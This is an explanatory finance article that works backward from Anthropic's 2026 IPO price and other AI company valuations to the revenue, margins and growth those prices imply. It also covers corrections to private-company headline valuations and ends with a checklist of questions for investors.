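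In practice the margin matters most, because analysts disagree about it far more than about the cost of capital, on which Damodaran and PitchBook's Rolfes are about two points apart. In the scenarios in Rolfes's June note, free cash flow (cash left after all costs and investment) ranges from 15% to 45% of revenue. Anthropic's value in those scenarios ranged from $180 billion to $1.65 trillion, though revenue also differed between them.

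Anthropic's results show how fast margins can move. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, notes that computing costs fell from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%. Rolfes had said the third quarter would be the real test, because Anthropic would start paying SpaceX full price for computing in July. Computing costs rose to about 58% of revenue that quarter. Two quarters of results aren't enough to determine what Anthropic's margin will be in 2036.

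The choice of years can make the same price look sensible or absurd. Rolfes calculates that May's $965 billion price requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, which means growth of at least 62% a year. Applying Damodaran's ten-year assumptions to the same price gives revenue of $584 billion in 2036 and growth of about 28% a year. Most of the difference comes from the dates. Rolfes's method assumes growth drops to 3% right after 2030, but a company that had just grown 62% a year would almost certainly be worth more than that assumption implies.

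Some published calculations leave out the return a buyer needs while waiting for revenue to grow. Phalippou, who teaches finance at Oxford, divides a $1.4 trillion valuation by a profit multiple of 25 to get $56 billion of profit, then assumes a 20% margin to get $280 billion of revenue. This simple calculation gives a useful minimum. But if Anthropic took ten years to reach $280 billion, it would still be worth $1.4 trillion, and a buyer would have earned nothing. For the buyer to earn 10% a year, revenue would have to reach about $726 billion by then.

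*'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the research firm New Constructs took a similar approach and found that Anthropic would need profits twice Nvidia's by 2035 to justify a $2 trillion price. The firm suggested that Anthropic may be worth $144 billion, only about $12 billion more than the cash and short-term investments the company held at the end of September. That leaves very little for a business with $68 billion of yearly sales. An investor could reject the $144 billion estimate and still find the comparison with Nvidia sobering.

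### The November listing

According to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026), investors who had projected a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic in August had by late October, before the shares went on sale, lowered their expectations to between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives a fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the final price.

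The table applies Damodaran's August assumptions to the offering price and to the first day's opening and closing prices, using about 18 billion fully diluted shares. Growth starts from October's $81 billion run rate, which buyers knew by then.

| Price per share | Value of the company | Revenue needed in ten years | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offering) | $1.50 trillion | $0.91 trillion | 27% |
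| $97 (first close) | $1.75 trillion | $1.06 trillion | 29% |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $2.02 trillion | $1.22 trillion | 31% |

The first trade was 34% above the offering price, but it implied only about four more percentage points of yearly growth. The calculation shows roughly how much growth a buyer at each price was betting on, but not which price was right, because nobody can forecast ten years of growth to within four points.

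Damodaran also valued the company in the usual direction, from a forecast to a price. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the valuation, gives his result as $1.48 trillion, very close to what buyers paid three weeks later. The valuation assumes revenue near $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a cost of capital of 9.74%. Putting that price, margin and cost of capital into the formula above gives revenue of $920 billion, so the two methods roughly agree.

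The range around that forecast is more useful to an investor than the $1.48 trillion figure. Damodaran's worst case for 2036 is $200 billion of revenue and his best is $1.5 trillion. With the other assumptions unchanged, the formula values Anthropic at about $320 billion in the worst case and $2.4 trillion in the best, or roughly $18 and $134 a share.

### Correcting the headline valuation of a private company

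A private company's headline valuation needs correcting because it applies the price of the newest shares to every share, even though the newest shares often come with better terms.

The claims startup raises $50 million at a post-money valuation of $410 million. The new investors get 12.2% of the company and the right to take their $50 million back first if someone buys it cheaply. Suppose there are two equally likely outcomes. In the good one, a buyer pays $574 million and the new investors take their 12.2%, which is $70 million. In the bad one, a buyer pays $30 million and they take all of it. Their average payout is $50 million, so they paid a fair price if we ignore the time value of money.

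But the average value of the whole company is $302 million, so the $410 million headline is 36% too high. The gap is proportionally larger for the founders and staff, whose shares are worth $360 million at the headline price but will bring them $252 million on average.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) measured this effect in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, a study of 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each class of shares from legal filings and used a model to value each class separately. Reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%.

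An earlier draft by Gornall and Strebulaev, in which the average was 50%, shows how common the special terms were:

- 32% of the unicorns had promised recent investors payment ahead of all other investors.
- 24% had given them a veto over going public at a lower price.
- 14% had guaranteed them a certain return if the company went public.

Common shares, the kind that staff usually own, had none of these protections and were overvalued by 58%, according to the draft. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

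The payments company Square raised money in 2014 at a headline valuation of $6 billion and guaranteed the new investors a return if it went public. It went public a year later, at a value before the offering of $2.66 billion (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Because of the guarantee, those investors received extra shares, which reduced the other owners' percentage stakes.

Dividing every private valuation by 1.48 would be a mistake, because the figure is an average from a model, the sample predates the AI boom, and the size of the error depends on each company's terms. If the terms are secret, it is sensible to test both the headline price and about two thirds of it. OpenAI was seeking $1.25 trillion in early December. Under Damodaran's assumptions, that price requires about $760 billion of revenue in ten years, and the reduced price requires about $510 billion. From a run rate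 of $50 billion, revenue would have to grow 31% or 26% a year, respectively.

Anthropic's listing removed most of this problem for its own shares. Preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones when a company goes public, and according to Anthropic's filing, its Class A and Class N shares have identical rights except for voting and conversion. The May valuation of $965 billion may have been somewhat too high for the reasons Gornall and Strebulaev give. The much higher listing price six months later doesn't show whether it was, because sales had grown so much in between.

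### What the calculation leaves out

Working back from a price gives the results a company would need to justify it, but an investor still has to judge how likely those results are. Damodaran says the August framework can't show whether Anthropic is worth $2 trillion.

The calculation also assumes that the company succeeds. If an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that the shares will end up worthless, the revenue needed if the company succeeds rises from $1.21 trillion to about $1.73 trillion. A 10% cost of capital covers above-average risk for a company that survives, so an investor who raises it and also allows separately for failure could count some of the same risk twice.

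The formula also assumes that Anthropic won't need to raise more money. Damodaran's October valuation assumes that every $3 of extra revenue takes $1 of investment. At that rate, growing from $68 billion to $1.2 trillion would take about $377 billion, and the company has $249 billion of cash. It could pay the rest out of profits. If it instead sold new shares equal to a tenth of the company, it would need about 11% more revenue for existing shareholders to earn the same return. Anthropic will probably spend its cash on growth, which is a reason not to subtract the cash from the price before starting.

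Phalippou objects that discounting cash flows from 2045 is pointless in an industry where the technological leader can change within months, and that the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics. He notes that in March 2026 the four leading developers had scores of around 1,500, within 22 points of each other, on Arena, a public ranking of AI models. He is right that the result is only as good as the inputs. But a buyer who refuses to do the calculation is still paying a price that depends on those inputs, without knowing what they are.

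### The case for changing the inputs

Optimists answer that today's products are a poor basis for forecasting revenue and margins. Their best evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. According to *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026), business users of Claude who don't use Claude Code spend less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of users, who do, spend about $1,500. A 2024 forecast based on chatbot subscriptions would have missed most of that revenue. A similar product for lawyers or accountants could change the forecast again.

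Price cuts have sometimes helped as well. Armstrong reports that quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132% after Anthropic cut the price of a leading model in November 2025. Anthropic also released better models over the same months, so the price cut can't explain all of the increase.

The largest change would come from AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In the November amendment, which Rijo quotes, the company says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If research gets much cheaper, the margin could rise well above 30%.

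These arguments are plausible, but rivals can use the same methods. If all the leading companies cut their costs, competition may pass most of the saving to customers. Armstrong cites Anthropic's statement that each new model cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%. If prices fall by as much, customers have to buy between a third and four fifths more tasks to keep revenue level. Phalippou also asks how much of the profit will go to chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers instead of model developers.

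The best response to an optimist is to ask which input will change and by how much. "AI will transform the economy" doesn't give a number to put in the formula. If the optimist instead predicts that the margin will reach 45% because models will do most of the research, the revenue needed at a price of $2 trillion falls from $1.21 trillion to $0.81 trillion, and an investor can check the margin against the accounts every quarter.

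### Questions to ask about any company

1. What is the price for all the shares, including options, and do the newest shares have better terms than the rest?
2. What was recognized revenue in the latest quarter, and how does it compare with the run rate?
3. What revenue would justify the price in ten years, and what yearly growth would that take?
4. What margin does that assume, and has the company or a similar one ever earned it?
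5. What share of a market built from real customers and prices would that revenue be, and what would be left for competitors?
6. If sales stopped growing now, how long would the cash cover the payments that the company can't cancel?
7. How much more money will the company have to raise before it pays its own way?
8. Which one of these answers would have to change for the shares to be cheap, and what evidence would show that it had?
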